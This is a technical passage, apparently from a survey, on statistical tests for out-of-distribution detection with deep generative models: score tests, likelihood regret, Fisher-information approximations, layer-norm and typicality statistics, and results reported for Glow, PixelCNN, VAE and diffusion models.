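The alternative θ̃ ≠ θ0 allows the parameter to differ from θ0 in any direction. The test covers all of these directions by rejecting only for large values of the statistic, because the statistic discards the direction. With a known standard deviation of 5, photographs of brightness 88 and 112 have scores of opposite sign, but both have a score statistic of 2.4² = 5.76. Buse squares the slope because we are "indifferent to the sign". *Tests of Statistical Hypotheses Concerning Several Parameters When the Number of Observations* (Wald, 1943) starts with a one-parameter test that rejects when √n|θ̂ − θ0| exceeds a constant, then extends it to several parameters.

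In 100 dimensions, an input from a Gaussian with mean θ̃ has an expected squared length of 100 + ‖θ̃‖². Shifting every coordinate of the mean by 0.63 raises the expected statistic from 100 to about 140, whether the shifts are up, down or mixed. Any nonzero shift of the mean makes small values less common, so a test that rejected small values would flag OOD inputs less often than clean ones.

S_W and S_S are nonnegative because they are squared lengths, and S_LR is nonnegative because θ̂ maximizes the likelihood. S_G can be negative when the log-likelihood is not concave, so a negative value from a neural network is not clearly evidence for either hypothesis.

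Bergamin and colleagues value one-sidedness because, when only large values count against the null, they can compute the p-value by counting calibration values, with no density to estimate and no setting to tune. A one-sided test on the raw log-likelihood would miss some OOD inputs, because they can be in either tail. For Glow trained on CIFAR-10, *Likelihood Regret* (Xiao, Yan and Amit, 2020) reports an average of 4.05 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 test images, 0.76 on images of one flat colour and 9.38 on random noise. The flat colours are in the high-likelihood tail with the house numbers, and the noise is in the low-likelihood tail.

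In the 100-dimensional Gaussian, however, the score statistic equals −2ℓ(θ0) plus a constant. Its upper tail is exactly the low-likelihood region, so the one-sided score test is equivalent to Bishop's threshold. The two tests differ when the likelihood does not determine the size of the gradient. For a PixelCNN++ (an improved PixelCNN) trained on FashionMNIST, Bergamin and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.076 against MNIST when low likelihood counts as OOD, and 0.882 when a large score statistic does. The digits have high likelihoods, but a small change to the network's weights would raise them much more than it would raise the likelihoods of clothing images.

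Even inside the model family, a departure from θ0 can lower the statistic for a single input. In the brightness family with both mean and variance as parameters, the score statistic for one photograph is (1 + z⁴)/2, where z is the photograph's distance from the mean in standard deviations under θ0. A source with mean 100 and standard deviation 1 belongs to the family and differs from θ0, but its photographs have z near zero and so have nearly the smallest statistic possible, 0.5. For a batch of 50 photographs from this source, the statistic is about 23, against an average of 2 for clean batches. Departures from θ0 thus reliably raise the statistic only in large samples. For one input, many departures raise it but not all do, and an input with a suspiciously small score passes the test.

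### Refitting a model to one input

The formulas for S_LR, S_W and S_G contain θ̂, so computing any of them requires fitting the model to the new data. Rodríguez notes that a likelihood ratio test generally requires two fitted models, a Wald test one, and a score test sometimes none. In OOD detection the operator has already fitted θ0, so the extra computation is one new fit for every input or batch. This fit is a single average for a Gaussian mean, but a network with millions of weights needs an optimization run for each image.

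A flexible family can fit any single input almost perfectly, which is a more serious problem than the computation needed for refitting. Suppose we refit both the mean and the variance of the brightness model to a photograph of brightness 112. The best mean is 112 and the best variance is as close to zero as we like, so the density at 112 has no upper limit and S_LR is infinite. An ordinary photograph of brightness 101 also has an infinite S_LR, so the statistic can't distinguish the two.

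For models that assign probabilities to discrete pixel values, such as a PixelCNN, the likelihood has a ceiling. No image can have a probability above 1, so ℓ(θ̂) is at most zero. A network flexible enough to memorize the image gets close to that ceiling, and then

$$S_{LR} \approx -2\,\ell(\theta_0) = -2\log p_{\theta_0}(\tilde x)$$

This is large when the original likelihood is low, so it ranks images exactly as Bishop's rule does and fails on house numbers in the same way. If the refit is flexible enough, the full likelihood ratio test is no better than the raw likelihood. To be useful, the refit must be restricted so that it raises the likelihood of clean inputs only a little and that of OOD inputs a lot.

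### Likelihood regret

Xiao and colleagues found such a restriction for variational autoencoders. Training a VAE yields weights θ0 for the decoder, which turns codes into images, and φ0 for the encoder, which proposes the codes. Let L(x; θ, φ) be the lower bound on log p_θ(x) that the two networks give together. The likelihood regret of an input is

$$R(x) = \max_{\varphi} L(x; \theta_0, \varphi) - L(x; \theta_0, \varphi_0)$$

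To compute the regret, they estimate the image's log-likelihood with the trained encoder, optimize the encoder on that image alone for a number of steps, estimate the log-likelihood again and subtract the first estimate from the second. The decoder stays fixed. The code is much smaller than the image, so even an ideal code can't make the decoder reproduce arbitrary pixels, which limits overfitting. They classify images with high regret as OOD.

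They also tried refitting the whole VAE. The table gives AUROCs for a VAE trained on CIFAR-10.

| OOD data | Likelihood | Regret, encoder refitted | Regret, whole VAE refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.193 | 0.875 | 0.195 |
| CelebA | 0.465 | 0.714 | 0.488 |
| LSUN (scenes) | 0.494 | 0.691 | 0.468 |
| Flat colour | 0.258 | 0.974 | 0.322 |
| Random noise | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.002 |

Refitting everything gives nearly the same AUROCs as the raw likelihood for the first four datasets. This is expected from the memorization argument, because the decoder in these experiments assigns probabilities to discrete pixel values. Noise is the exception because it gained less than almost every clean image, even though its likelihood starts so low that a complete refit would give it the largest gain. The optimizer probably can't memorize thousands of unrelated pixels in a limited number of steps.

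Refitting only the encoder worked well on most of these datasets, and on FashionMNIST against MNIST it raised the AUROC from 0.201 to 0.988. The refit took under 0.3 seconds per image, about as long as estimating the likelihood. Optimizing the code's mean and variance instead of the encoder's weights gave slightly lower AUROCs (0.843 for SVHN). The weakest results were on CelebA and LSUN, whose textures resemble those of CIFAR-10.

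Likelihood regret measures how poor the trained encoder's proposal is for a given input. This is a reasonable sign that the input is unfamiliar, but it is not the likelihood ratio statistic S_LR of the fitted generative model. A VAE's likelihood p_θ(x) depends on the decoder and the distribution of codes but not on the encoder, which is used only to compute a lower bound on it. A better encoder therefore tightens the bound without changing the likelihood.

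Likelihood regret is also specific to VAEs, because a PixelCNN or a flow has no encoder of this kind to refit. In *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models*, Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2021) object to it for this reason and because optimizing a large network for every input is slow. Xiao and colleagues thought it could extend to other models if someone identified a suitable part to optimize.

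### One step instead of a refit

A general alternative is to refit all the parameters but stop early. Bergamin and colleagues tried this for the Wald and gradient statistics, approximating θ̂ with a few steps of a gradient-based optimizer from θ0. The updates were very unstable and caused computational problems. Bergamin and colleagues give no figures, so it is hard to know how much depended on the choice of optimizer and step size. Some dependence is unavoidable. After a single plain gradient step of size η, the displacement is η∇ℓ(θ0) and S_G equals η‖∇ℓ(θ0)‖², which is the squared length of the score multiplied by a step size the tester chose. After several steps, its value also depends on the path the optimizer took.

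The Fisher information supplies a natural step. Near θ0, approximate the log-likelihood by a quadratic with the average curvature:

$$\ell(\theta_0 + \delta) \approx \ell(\theta_0) + \nabla\ell(\theta_0)^T\delta - \tfrac12\,\delta^T I(\theta_0)\,\delta$$

The right side is largest at δ = I(θ0)⁻¹∇ℓ(θ0), and twice its rise from θ0 to that point is

$$\nabla\ell(\theta_0)^T I(\theta_0)^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(\theta_0) = S_S$$

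Replacing θ̂ − θ0 with the same δ also turns the gradient statistic into S_S, and it does the same to the Wald statistic if the information is taken at θ0. The other three statistics therefore all reduce to the score statistic when a single well-scaled step replaces the refit. Because that step is based on the slope at θ0, it can't end up at a distant set of weights that memorizes the image. In the brightness family with free mean and variance, S_LR is infinite for every photograph, but the score statistic is 17.1 for brightness 112 and 0.5 for 101.

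Choi and colleagues derive the same statistic from a more stable refit. They imagine adding the new input to the N clean inputs and refitting the model to all of them, rather than to the new input alone. They then measure how much moving the parameters from the old optimum to the new one improves the fit to this enlarged dataset. The clean inputs keep the parameters from moving far, so memorization is not a concern. A second-order approximation of the gain is proportional to S_S, with the information estimated from clean data. With the four clean photographs and a fixed variance of 25, adding one of brightness 112 moves the mean only from 100 to 102.4. Twice the gain in log-likelihood is 5.76/5, which is the score statistic, 5.76, divided by the number of photographs, now five. Dividing by a constant doesn't change the order of the inputs, so both refits give the same ranking here.

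Montazeran and Köthe (2025), in *OOD Detection with immature Models*, also use gradients in place of refits, because they consider retraining on each new input computationally prohibitive. They measure the size of the score in each layer of a Glow model, and large values again count as OOD. They report that models stopped early in training mostly detect OOD inputs at least as well as fully trained models. This is useful in practice but does not fit well with the parametric theory, which treats θ0 as the maximum likelihood fit to the clean data.

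Lemonte and Ferrari compared the power of all four tests against alternatives close to θ0 and found that none is always best, so choosing the score statistic for convenience doesn't mean accepting a generally weaker test. For a Gaussian mean with known variance, the four have equal power. For a Gaussian variance with known mean, the gradient test is the most powerful when the variance has increased, followed by the score, likelihood ratio and Wald tests, and the order reverses when the variance has decreased. These are large-sample results, so they offer only loose guidance for one image and millions of parameters. Buse also cautions that the hill picture is local, because if the log-likelihood has several peaks, the slope at θ0 is informative about the highest one only when θ0 is close enough to it.

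Computing the score statistic for one image requires the gradient at θ0 and the inverse of I(θ0). The gradient takes one backward pass through the network, the same calculation that training performs at every step. The inverse is the same for every image, but it is difficult to compute because a network with a million weights has an information matrix with a trillion entries. Any practical score test therefore has to approximate the inverse.

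## Computing the score test for a neural network

Dauncey and colleagues calculate that the Fisher information matrix in the score statistic would take up about 7,700 terabytes for their Glow model, which has about 44 million parameters, at four bytes per entry. Inverting the matrix would be harder still, because the computation required grows with the cube of the number of parameters.

A bigger computer might not help, because the matrix may have no inverse. Bergamin and colleagues point out that deep generative models are typically not identifiable, meaning that different parameter settings can give the same distribution. Suppose we write the mean brightness as a + b, with two parameters instead of one, and fix the variance at 25. Raising a by 1 and lowering b by 1 changes nothing, so no photograph carries information about the difference between them. The Fisher information is

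$$I = \frac{1}{25}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

Its determinant is zero, so it has no inverse. Neural networks have many such redundancies. In a network whose units pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, doubling all the weights into a unit, including its constant term, and halving the weights out of it leaves the output unchanged.

### From the gradient norm to a diagonal matrix

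The simplest substitute for the Fisher information matrix is the identity matrix, which turns the score statistic into the squared length of the gradient. It needs no preparation, but the result depends on an arbitrary choice of parameters. For example, in the brightness family with free mean and variance, the log-likelihood of a photograph of brightness 112 has a derivative of 0.48 for the mean and 0.095 for the variance, so the variance contributes 4% of the squared length. If the second parameter is the standard deviation instead, its derivative is 0.95 and it contributes 80%. Both choices describe the same model, and the exact score statistic is 17.1 for both because the Fisher information changes along with the derivatives.

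In a network, each layer has its own arbitrary scale. Dauncey and colleagues found that gradient norms differ by orders of magnitude between layers of the same model. The norm of the whole gradient therefore mostly reflects a few layers and loses any signal in the others.

Bergamin and colleagues correct for scale with a diagonal matrix. For each parameter θ_j, they average the squared derivative over the T training images and add a small constant ε = 10⁻⁸ to avoid dividing by zero. If g_j is the derivative for the new input, the statistic is

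$$\hat I_j = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\frac{\partial \log p_{\theta_0}(x_t)}{\partial \theta_j}\right)^2 + \varepsilon, \qquad \hat S = \sum_j \frac{g_j^2}{\hat I_j}$$

Each parameter's gradient is now measured relative to its usual size on clean data. For 44 million parameters, the diagonal of the Fisher information takes 176 megabytes. The Fisher information is defined as an average over samples from the model, but sampling from a PixelCNN is slow because it generates images one pixel at a time. Training images give the same average if the model is correct.

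The table gives AUROCs for models that Bergamin and colleagues trained on the simpler collection of each pair. RMSProp and Adam are training algorithms.

| Model | SVHN against CIFAR-10: gradient norm | SVHN against CIFAR-10: diagonal | MNIST against FashionMNIST: gradient norm | MNIST against FashionMNIST: diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelCNN++ | 0.267 | 0.954 | 0.853 | 0.999 |
| Glow (RMSProp) | 0.918 | 0.982 | 0.994 | 0.994 |
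| Glow (Adam) | 0.566 | 0.964 | 0.651 | 0.999 |
| Hierarchical VAE | 0.101 | 0.986 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

With CIFAR-10 as the training data and SVHN as the OOD data, the gradient norm did better than the diagonal statistic for all five models tested, for example 0.801 against 0.641 for a PixelCNN++. The two PixelCNN++ results together suggest that this is not a point in the gradient norm's favour, because SVHN house numbers tended to have larger gradients than CIFAR-10 photographs whichever dataset the model was trained on. The gradient norm therefore seems to respond partly to the kind of image, much as the raw likelihood does, and it succeeds when the OOD images are the kind with large gradients.

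### What the diagonal leaves out

A diagonal matrix ignores correlations between parameters. In the a + b example, its two entries are both 1/25, and the statistic for brightness 112 is 11.52 instead of 5.76 because it counts the same evidence once for each parameter. The error is harmless here because it doubles the statistic for every photograph. In a network, the diagonal statistic gives too much weight to image features that affect many more parameters than others do.

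Dauncey and colleagues measured the ignored entries using 1,024 samples from a Glow model trained on CelebA. They computed a small block of the Fisher matrix for about 50 weights in each layer, and the diagonal entries were on average about five times as large as the others. They take this as support for dropping the off-diagonal entries, but those are far more numerous. If 50 weights have equal scales and every pair has a correlation of 0.2, the diagonal approximation overstates evidence in the direction they all share by a factor of almost 11.

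Bergamin and colleagues acknowledge that their method is crude, quoting Yann LeCun, who used a similar approximation in 1987 and called it "outrageously simplifying". They found that the score statistic does somewhat worse on the larger models needed for colour images, and suggest the diagonal approximation as a possible reason. Dauncey and colleagues object that the constant ε wipes out the information in layers whose gradient values are far below 10⁻⁸. Raising the diagonal entries to the power 0.75, to soften extreme values, slightly lowered the AUROC of a PixelCNN++ for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, from 0.707 to 0.688.

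### The procedure for one image

With the diagonal approximation, the complete score test for a single image has four steps:

1. Fit the model to the training images.
2. Compute the gradient for each training image separately, square its entries and average them over the images. Adding ε gives the diagonal.
3. For each image in the calibration set, compute the gradient, divide its squared entries by the diagonal and add them up. Keep the list of results.
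4. Compute the same sum for the new image. The p-value is the share of the list that is larger.

Only the last step must be repeated for each new image, and it takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. Bergamin and colleagues used 3,000 calibration images for CIFAR-10.

The second step takes the most computation. Neural network software normally returns the sum of the gradients over a batch of images, which is enough for training. Computing the diagonal requires each image's own gradient, because the gradients must be squared before they are summed. If a weight has derivatives 3 and −3 for two images, the square of the sum is zero, but the sum of the squares is 18. Bergamin and colleagues therefore processed the images one at a time, though they recommend BackPACK, a software library that returns a separate gradient for each image in a batch. Faster methods like this exist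 for simple fully connected and convolutional networks.

Diffusion models add to the computation. In Dauncey and colleagues' model, the lower bound on the likelihood involves 1,000 denoising steps, and a forward and backward pass through all of them takes about a minute per image. They use only the last step, which turns a very slightly noisy image into a clean one. This makes the test fast enough to be practical, but the gradient is then of only one term of the bound instead of the whole likelihood.

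### Better axes for each layer

Choi and colleagues approximate the correlations within each layer using the eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker factorization (EKFAC), a method from optimization, and treat the layers as independent.

A fully connected layer has input vector h and output vector a, and δ is the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to a. The derivative with respect to the weight from input i to output j is hᵢδⱼ, so the layer's gradient is the matrix G = hδᵀ. If the layer has 400 inputs and 400 outputs, it has 160,000 weights, and its exact Fisher matrix has 25.6 billion entries. EKFAC uses two smaller matrices with 320,000 entries in total, A = E[hhᵀ] and B = E[δδᵀ], where the averages are over clean data.

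EKFAC rotates the gradient G onto axes defined by the eigenvectors of A and B. If these eigenvectors are the columns of U_A and U_B, the rotated gradient is U_AᵀGU_B. EKFAC averages the square of each rotated entry over clean images. The layer's score statistic for a new image is the sum of that image's squared rotated entries, each divided by the corresponding clean-image average. This is still a diagonal approximation, but the gradient's entries are less correlated along the new axes.

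In the a + b example, the new axes point along a + b and a − b. The information is 2/25 along the first axis and zero along the second. For brightness 112, the gradient lies entirely along the first axis and has squared length 0.461. Dividing this by 2/25 gives 5.76, the correct value.

The layers' statistics have different scales, so Choi and colleagues standardize each one using its mean and standard deviation on clean data. Their OOD score, ROSE, is the largest of these values, or zero if all are negative, so a single unusual layer is enough to flag an image.

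On a VAE trained on FashionMNIST, EKFAC did slightly better than the plain diagonal at detecting a mixture of OOD collections (AUROC 0.998 against 0.980), and by a wider margin at detecting random noise (0.992 against 0.885). Choi and colleagues varied the number of clean images used to estimate the Fisher matrix from ten to 10,000, and detection was already good with ten. Their method processed about 110 images per second, compared with 2.5 for likelihood regret.

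For a VAE trained on CIFAR-10, ROSE reached an AUROC of 0.907 against SVHN and 0.778 against CelebA, but only 0.526 against the LSUN scenes. It was fairly stable when the brightness of the CelebA photographs varied from a fifth to nearly twice the original. Its AUROC stayed between 0.774 and 0.976, while that of a likelihood ratio with a background model trained on randomly damaged images ranged from 0.010 to 0.870.

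For these VAE results, Choi and colleagues use gradients for the encoder's convolutional layers. The encoder is not part of the distribution p_θ, so this is not quite the score test of a fitted generative model. As with likelihood regret, a large value means that the encoder handles the image badly.

The Glow experiments switched to the plain diagonal and used only one type of layer, the invertible 1×1 convolutions that mix channels, to save time. With these choices, a Glow model trained on FashionMNIST had an AUROC of just 0.562 against MNIST. Using all convolutional layers raised it to 0.733 but lowered the AUROC for the mixture of OOD collections from 0.885 to 0.857. The choice of layers can therefore matter more than the choice between a diagonal and EKFAC, and one cannot tell from clean data alone which layers to use.

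### One number per layer

Dauncey and colleagues use all the layers but approximate the Fisher information much more crudely, using a multiple of the identity, c_j I, for each layer j. The score statistic for layer j is then f_j/c_j, where f_j is the squared length of the gradient with respect to that layer's weights.

They don't need to estimate c_j. In theory, a layer's score statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as the layer has weights, and the logarithm of such a variable is close to normal. They fit a normal distribution with mean μ_j and variance σ_j² to the values of log f_j on clean images kept out of training. The constant c_j only shifts the logarithm, so the fitted mean absorbs it. The OOD score is the negative log density of all the layers' values together:

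$$S(x) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j}\left(\frac{\log f_j(x)-\mu_j}{\sigma_j}\right)^2 + \text{constant}$$

The paper's Glow model has 1,353 layers, so the method stores 2,706 numbers, two per layer, instead of 7,700 terabytes. Rescaling all of a layer's weights by the same factor doesn't change the score, which fixes the main problem with the plain gradient norm.

Because of the squares, the method also counts unusually small gradients as evidence, so it can flag an image whose score is too close to zero. The classical score test is one-sided and would pass that image.

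The formula also treats layers as independent. Dauncey and colleagues found that the gradient norms of adjacent layers are strongly correlated, though the correlation fades quickly for layers further apart. The formula therefore counts some of the evidence from neighbouring layers more than once. Montazeran and Köthe, who use the same score, report that its distribution is skewed to the right and attribute this to those correlations. A threshold derived by assuming independence would flag too many clean images, so the total score needs calibration as well.

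Other methods compress the Fisher matrix differently or avoid it. *Sketched Lanczos uncertainty score* (Miani, Beretta and Hauberg, 2024) keeps a compressed summary of the matrix's leading eigenvectors, using memory that grows only with the logarithm of the number of parameters. *SCOPED* (Barkley, 2025) tests images with a diffusion model using roughly one forward pass and one derivative calculation. Its "score" is the gradient with respect to the image, not the parameters, so it is not a version of Rao's test. The test that Bomatter and colleagues apply to a flow's noise vector also needs no Fisher matrix.

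### The Fisher kernel and the Mahalanobis score

The score test is closely related to the two-sample approach, which compares the average features of new and clean data. Bergamin and colleagues use the features of the Fisher kernel, which Tommi Jaakkola and David Haussler introduced in the 1990s:

$$\Phi(x) = I(\theta_0)^{-1/2}\,\nabla\log p_{\theta_0}(x)$$

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the training data and one new input x̃ is the distance between Φ(x̃) and the average of Φ over the training data. When the parameters maximize the likelihood of the training data, the training gradients sum to zero, so the average of Φ is also zero. The MMD is then the length of Φ(x̃), which is the square root of the score statistic, so the two rank inputs identically.

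The score statistic and the MMD differ if training stops before the likelihood reaches its maximum. Suppose the brightness model has a mean of 98 instead of the training mean of 100, with the variance fixed at 25. The score statistic is zero at 98, so it measures distance from the wrong centre. The MMD subtracts the average training gradient, which moves the centre back to 100.

With the diagonal matrix, Bergamin and colleagues found that the two statistics usually had AUROCs within 0.01 of each other, so they kept the simpler score statistic. With the identity matrix, the AUROCs sometimes differed much more. For one Glow model trained on MNIST and tested on FashionMNIST, the gradient norm had an AUROC of 0.994 and the MMD 0.661. For the Glow model trained with the other algorithm, the figures were 0.651 and 0.912. The average training gradient can't have been negligible in these models,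 although dividing by the diagonal seems to have made it unimportant.

The Mahalanobis score, a popular OOD score for classifiers, turns out to be a special case. It takes the vector z of features that a trained classifier computes just before its output layer, and fits a Gaussian to each class k, with mean μ_k and a covariance matrix Σ shared by all classes. The OOD score is the squared distance to the nearest class:

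$$\min_k\,(z-\mu_k)^T\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu_k)$$

Bergamin and colleagues treat the Gaussians as one generative model of z whose only free parameters are the class means. If the classes are well separated, the log-likelihood of an input near class k has gradient Σ⁻¹(z − μ_k) with respect to μ_k and a gradient close to zero with respect to the other means. The Fisher information for μ_k is about π_kΣ⁻¹, where π_k is the share of class k in the data. The score statistic is therefore the squared Mahalanobis distance to class k divided by π_k, and with equal class sizes it ranks inputs the same way as the Mahalanobis score. The Fisher matrix is easy to handle here because the model has so few parameters.

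### Recoding the data

The score also has a theoretical advantage over the likelihood because it doesn't depend on how the data are represented. Le Lan and Dinh argue that an OOD detector should give the same answer after any reversible recoding of its inputs, since no information has changed. They show that density thresholds don't meet this requirement even when the density model is perfect.

We can replace each brightness value with the probability that the fitted Gaussian assigns to lower values. A brightness of 100 becomes 0.5, and 112 becomes 0.992. Under the fitted model, the recoded values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their density is 1 throughout that range. Bishop's threshold flags 112 on the original scale, but it can't separate 112 from 100 on the new scale because both have the same density.

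Dauncey and colleagues measured how log-likelihood changes when real images are recoded from red, green and blue to hue, saturation and value. For the first 20 CIFAR-10 test images, the change ranged from 0.18 to 1.76 bits per dimension. That range is wider than the average gap of about 1.1 between CIFAR-10 and SVHN that first drew attention to the problem, so recoding could reverse the ranking of some pairs of images.

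The score does not change, and the proof takes two lines. Let t = T(x) be the recoded input. By the change-of-variables formula,

$$\log p_\theta^{\text{new}}(t) = \log p_\theta(x) - \log\left|\det\frac{\partial T}{\partial x}\right|$$

The last term depends on the image but not on θ, so its gradient with respect to θ is zero. The gradients are therefore equal, and so are the Fisher information and the score statistic. In the brightness example with known variance, the statistic for the recoded photograph is still 5.76. Dauncey and colleagues prove the same result for the lower bound of a VAE.

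Likelihood ratios also have this property, because the extra term appears in both likelihoods and cancels. In practice, the ratio can still depend on how the data are coded if the rival model does. Dauncey and colleagues note that this happens with a background model trained on images with uniformly random pixels, since values that are uniform in one colour system are not uniform in another.

This argument applies only if the model's distribution stays the same and just its description changes. A network trained from scratch on recoded images would generally learn a different distribution, because its architecture suits some codings better than others. Recoding also cannot fully explain the house-number result. A PixelCNN assigns probabilities to discrete pixel values, and a reversible recoding does not change those probabilities, yet the model still assigns too much probability to house-number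 images.

### Layer norms against typicality

Dauncey and colleagues compared their layer norms with the typicality statistic. They trained models on each of five collections and tested them on the other four, for 20 pairs in total. Besides SVHN, CelebA and CIFAR-10, they used GTSRB (German traffic signs) and ImageNet32 (a large, varied collection shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels). The table gives the AUROC for single images, averaged over the four OOD collections.

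| Trained on | Glow, typicality | Glow, layer norms | Diffusion, typicality | Diffusion, layer norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.976 | 0.975 | 0.981 | 0.929 |
| CelebA | 0.848 | 0.980 | 0.832 | 0.976 |
| GTSRB | 0.611 | 0.948 | 0.503 | 0.661 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.656 | 0.721 | 0.671 | 0.565 |
| ImageNet32 | 0.537 | 0.634 | 0.535 | 0.501 |
| All 20 pairs | 0.726 | 0.852 | 0.704 | 0.726 |

With Glow, the layer norms had a higher AUROC than typicality on 17 of the 20 pairs. With the diffusion model, each statistic had the higher AUROC on ten. The layer norms trailed typicality by the most on the standard pair, CIFAR-10 against SVHN, where their AUROC was 0.557 and typicality's was 0.901. Dauncey and colleagues suggest that Glow benefits from having more layers, 1,353 compared with 276 for the diffusion model.

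The choice of denoising step probably contributes as well. In tests on batches of five images, the layer norms' AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN was 0.846 with the last denoising step and 0.935 with a step that starts from a noisier image. Typicality's AUROC was above 0.99 in both cases. But noisier steps did worse on average over all dataset pairs, so an operator without OOD data would have no reason to choose one.

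Neither statistic worked with a VAE that generated poor images, where all the AUROCs for single inputs were below 0.67. Dauncey and colleagues conclude that detection depends mainly on how well the model has captured its training data. They did not run the methods of Bergamin and colleagues or Choi and colleagues, and say they don't claim to do better than either.

### Partly trained models

Montazeran and Köthe question whether a better model detects better. They trained Glow for 250 epochs (passes through the training data) on the same five collections, computed the layer norms at several earlier points, and compared an early model with the final one. For single images, the early model did at least as well on 17 of the 20 pairs.

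Many of the differences are tiny, but those for SVHN are larger. After ten epochs, a model trained on SVHN had an AUROC of 0.977 against CIFAR-10 and 0.983 against ImageNet32. After 250 epochs, these had fallen to 0.924 and 0.909, although the generated images had improved. Montazeran and Köthe believe that detection relies mostly on textures and colours, which a model learns early.

Stopping training early can also worsen detection. A model trained on ImageNet32 scored 0.895 against SVHN after 40 epochs and 0.999 at the end of training. A model trained on CIFAR-10 scored 0.589 against ImageNet32 when stopped early and 0.700 at the end.

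The comparison is biased towards early stopping, because the early model is chosen from about ten candidates and the choice differs between collections. For CIFAR-10, the early model comes from epoch 100 for single images but epoch 50 for batches of five. Montazeran and Köthe give no rule for finding the right epoch without OOD data. They also fit the normal distributions to the same test split they use for the in-distribution evaluation images, which may make both models look slightly better than they are.

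Some of the differences may be due to chance. Bergamin and colleagues compared two checkpoints from the same training run of a Glow model on CIFAR-10, both with a log-likelihood of 3.62 bits per dimension. The diagonal score statistic had an AUROC of 0.794 against SVHN at one checkpoint and 0.689 at the other. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the AUROC of Montazeran and Köthe's early model is 0.047 higher than that of their final one, which is less than half the difference between the two Glow checkpoints.

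The results suggest that training to convergence is often unnecessary for layer norms. The method compares each norm with its values on clean images, computed with the same model, so it doesn't need the average training gradient to be zero.

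## Tests based on the likelihood value and on a flow's noise vector

The score test and the layer norms need a gradient with respect to the model's parameters for each image. Typicality tests use only the value of the log-likelihood, and noise-space tests use only the noise vector that a flow maps the image to. Neither kind measures whether other parameters would fit the image better.

### The typical set

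The Gaussian from the earlier example has D = 100 independent coordinates with mean 0 and variance 1. Its density is highest at the origin, but draws almost never land near there because the region has too little volume to hold much probability. The squared length of a draw averages 100, and about 95% of draws have a length between 8.6 and 11.4, so most lie in a shell of radius √D = 10. With 3,072 coordinates, the radius is 55.4, and about 95% of draws have a length within 1.4 of it.

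Information theory generalizes this shell. Let H be the entropy of p, the average of −log p(x) over draws from p. A sequence of n inputs belongs to the typical set, with tolerance ε, if

$$\left|-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i) - H\right| \le \varepsilon$$

By the law of large numbers, nearly every long sequence drawn from p is typical. For one draw from the Gaussian,

$$-\log p(x) = \tfrac{D}{2}\log(2\pi) + \tfrac12\|x\|^2, \qquad H = \tfrac{D}{2}\log(2\pi) + \tfrac{D}{2}$$

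The difference is ½(‖x‖² − D), which is zero exactly on the shell of radius √D.

A single image is a sequence of length one, so the law of large numbers does not apply to it directly. Nalisnick and colleagues argue that the image's many coordinates can take the place of many inputs, since their log-densities also add up. This works when the coordinates are independent. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, caution that they know of concentration results only for special kinds of distribution, which don't cover photographs in general. The log-likelihoods of real photographs vary widely, so their shell may be thick.

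Still, the FashionMNIST model used by Nalisnick and colleagues behaved rather like the Gaussian. It gave an all-black image the highest density of any input they tried, but never generated one. Researchers dispute whether typicality also explains the house-number result.

### The typicality statistic

For one input, the statistic is the distance between its negative log-likelihood and an estimate Ĥ of the entropy:

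$$T(x) = \left|-\log p_{\theta_0}(x) - \hat H\right|$$

For a batch, the average negative log-likelihood replaces the first term. The absolute value makes T large both for house numbers, whose log-likelihoods are too high, and for random noise, whose log-likelihoods are too low. The test therefore rejects only for large T, which makes it one-sided, like the score test.

In the 100-dimensional Gaussian with an unknown mean, the score statistic is S_S = ‖x‖² and the typicality statistic is ½|S_S − 100|. Both tests therefore depend only on ‖x‖², but the typicality test also flags small values. If every coordinate's mean shifts by 0.63, then at the 5% level the score test has a power of about 79% and the typicality test about 74%, because part of the typicality test's false positive rate comes from small values. If the mean stays at zero and every variance falls to 0.5, the score test flags almost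 no inputs and the typicality test flags more than 99% of them.

The typicality test needs many dimensions to do this. For the single brightness variable, T = ½|z² − 1|, where z is the distance from the mean in standard deviations. At the peak, T is 0.5, which is below the 5% test's threshold of 1.42. The test therefore flags only the tails, as Bishop's rule does, and misses the narrow source with standard deviation 1.

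Estimating the entropy from training images instead of model samples sometimes made a large difference. For a Glow model trained on FashionMNIST, Nalisnick and colleagues tested batches of 25 images from NotMNIST, a collection of letters in many fonts. The test flagged every batch when it used the training-data estimate but none when it used the sample-based estimate, mainly because the likelihoods of the model's own samples were more spread out.

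The threshold comes from bootstrapping 5,000 clean images kept out of training. For each batch size M, 50 batches are drawn with replacement, the statistic is computed for each, and the 99% quantile of the 50 values becomes the threshold. Larger batches have less variable averages, so each M needs its own threshold. The thresholds are computed before deployment, and testing a new batch then requires only its log-likelihoods. With 50 resampled batches, the 99% quantile depends on the largest one or two values, so the actual false positive rate can easily differ from the nominal 1%.

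The table gives the percentage of batches that the test flagged. The false positive rates are ranges over the three batch sizes.

| Fitted model | OOD data | False positive rate | Batches of 2 | Batches of 10 | Batches of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, FashionMNIST | MNIST | 1–2% | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 1–2% | 8% | 69% | 100% |
| PixelCNN, FashionMNIST | MNIST | 3–5% | 56% | 100% | 100% |
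| PixelCNN, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 3–5% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| VAE, FashionMNIST | MNIST | 3–4% | 37% | 94% | 96% |
| Glow, SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0–2% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 1% | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, ImageNet | SVHN | 1% | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 1% | 2% | 20% | 74% |

With ten images per batch, the test detects the house numbers that Bishop's threshold missed. An ordinary t-test for a difference in average log-likelihood does nearly as well in most cases. For the CIFAR-10 model, it flagged 44% of pairs of house numbers at the same 1% false positive rate. The improvement over Bishop's rule therefore comes from testing both tails, and the bootstrap adds little.

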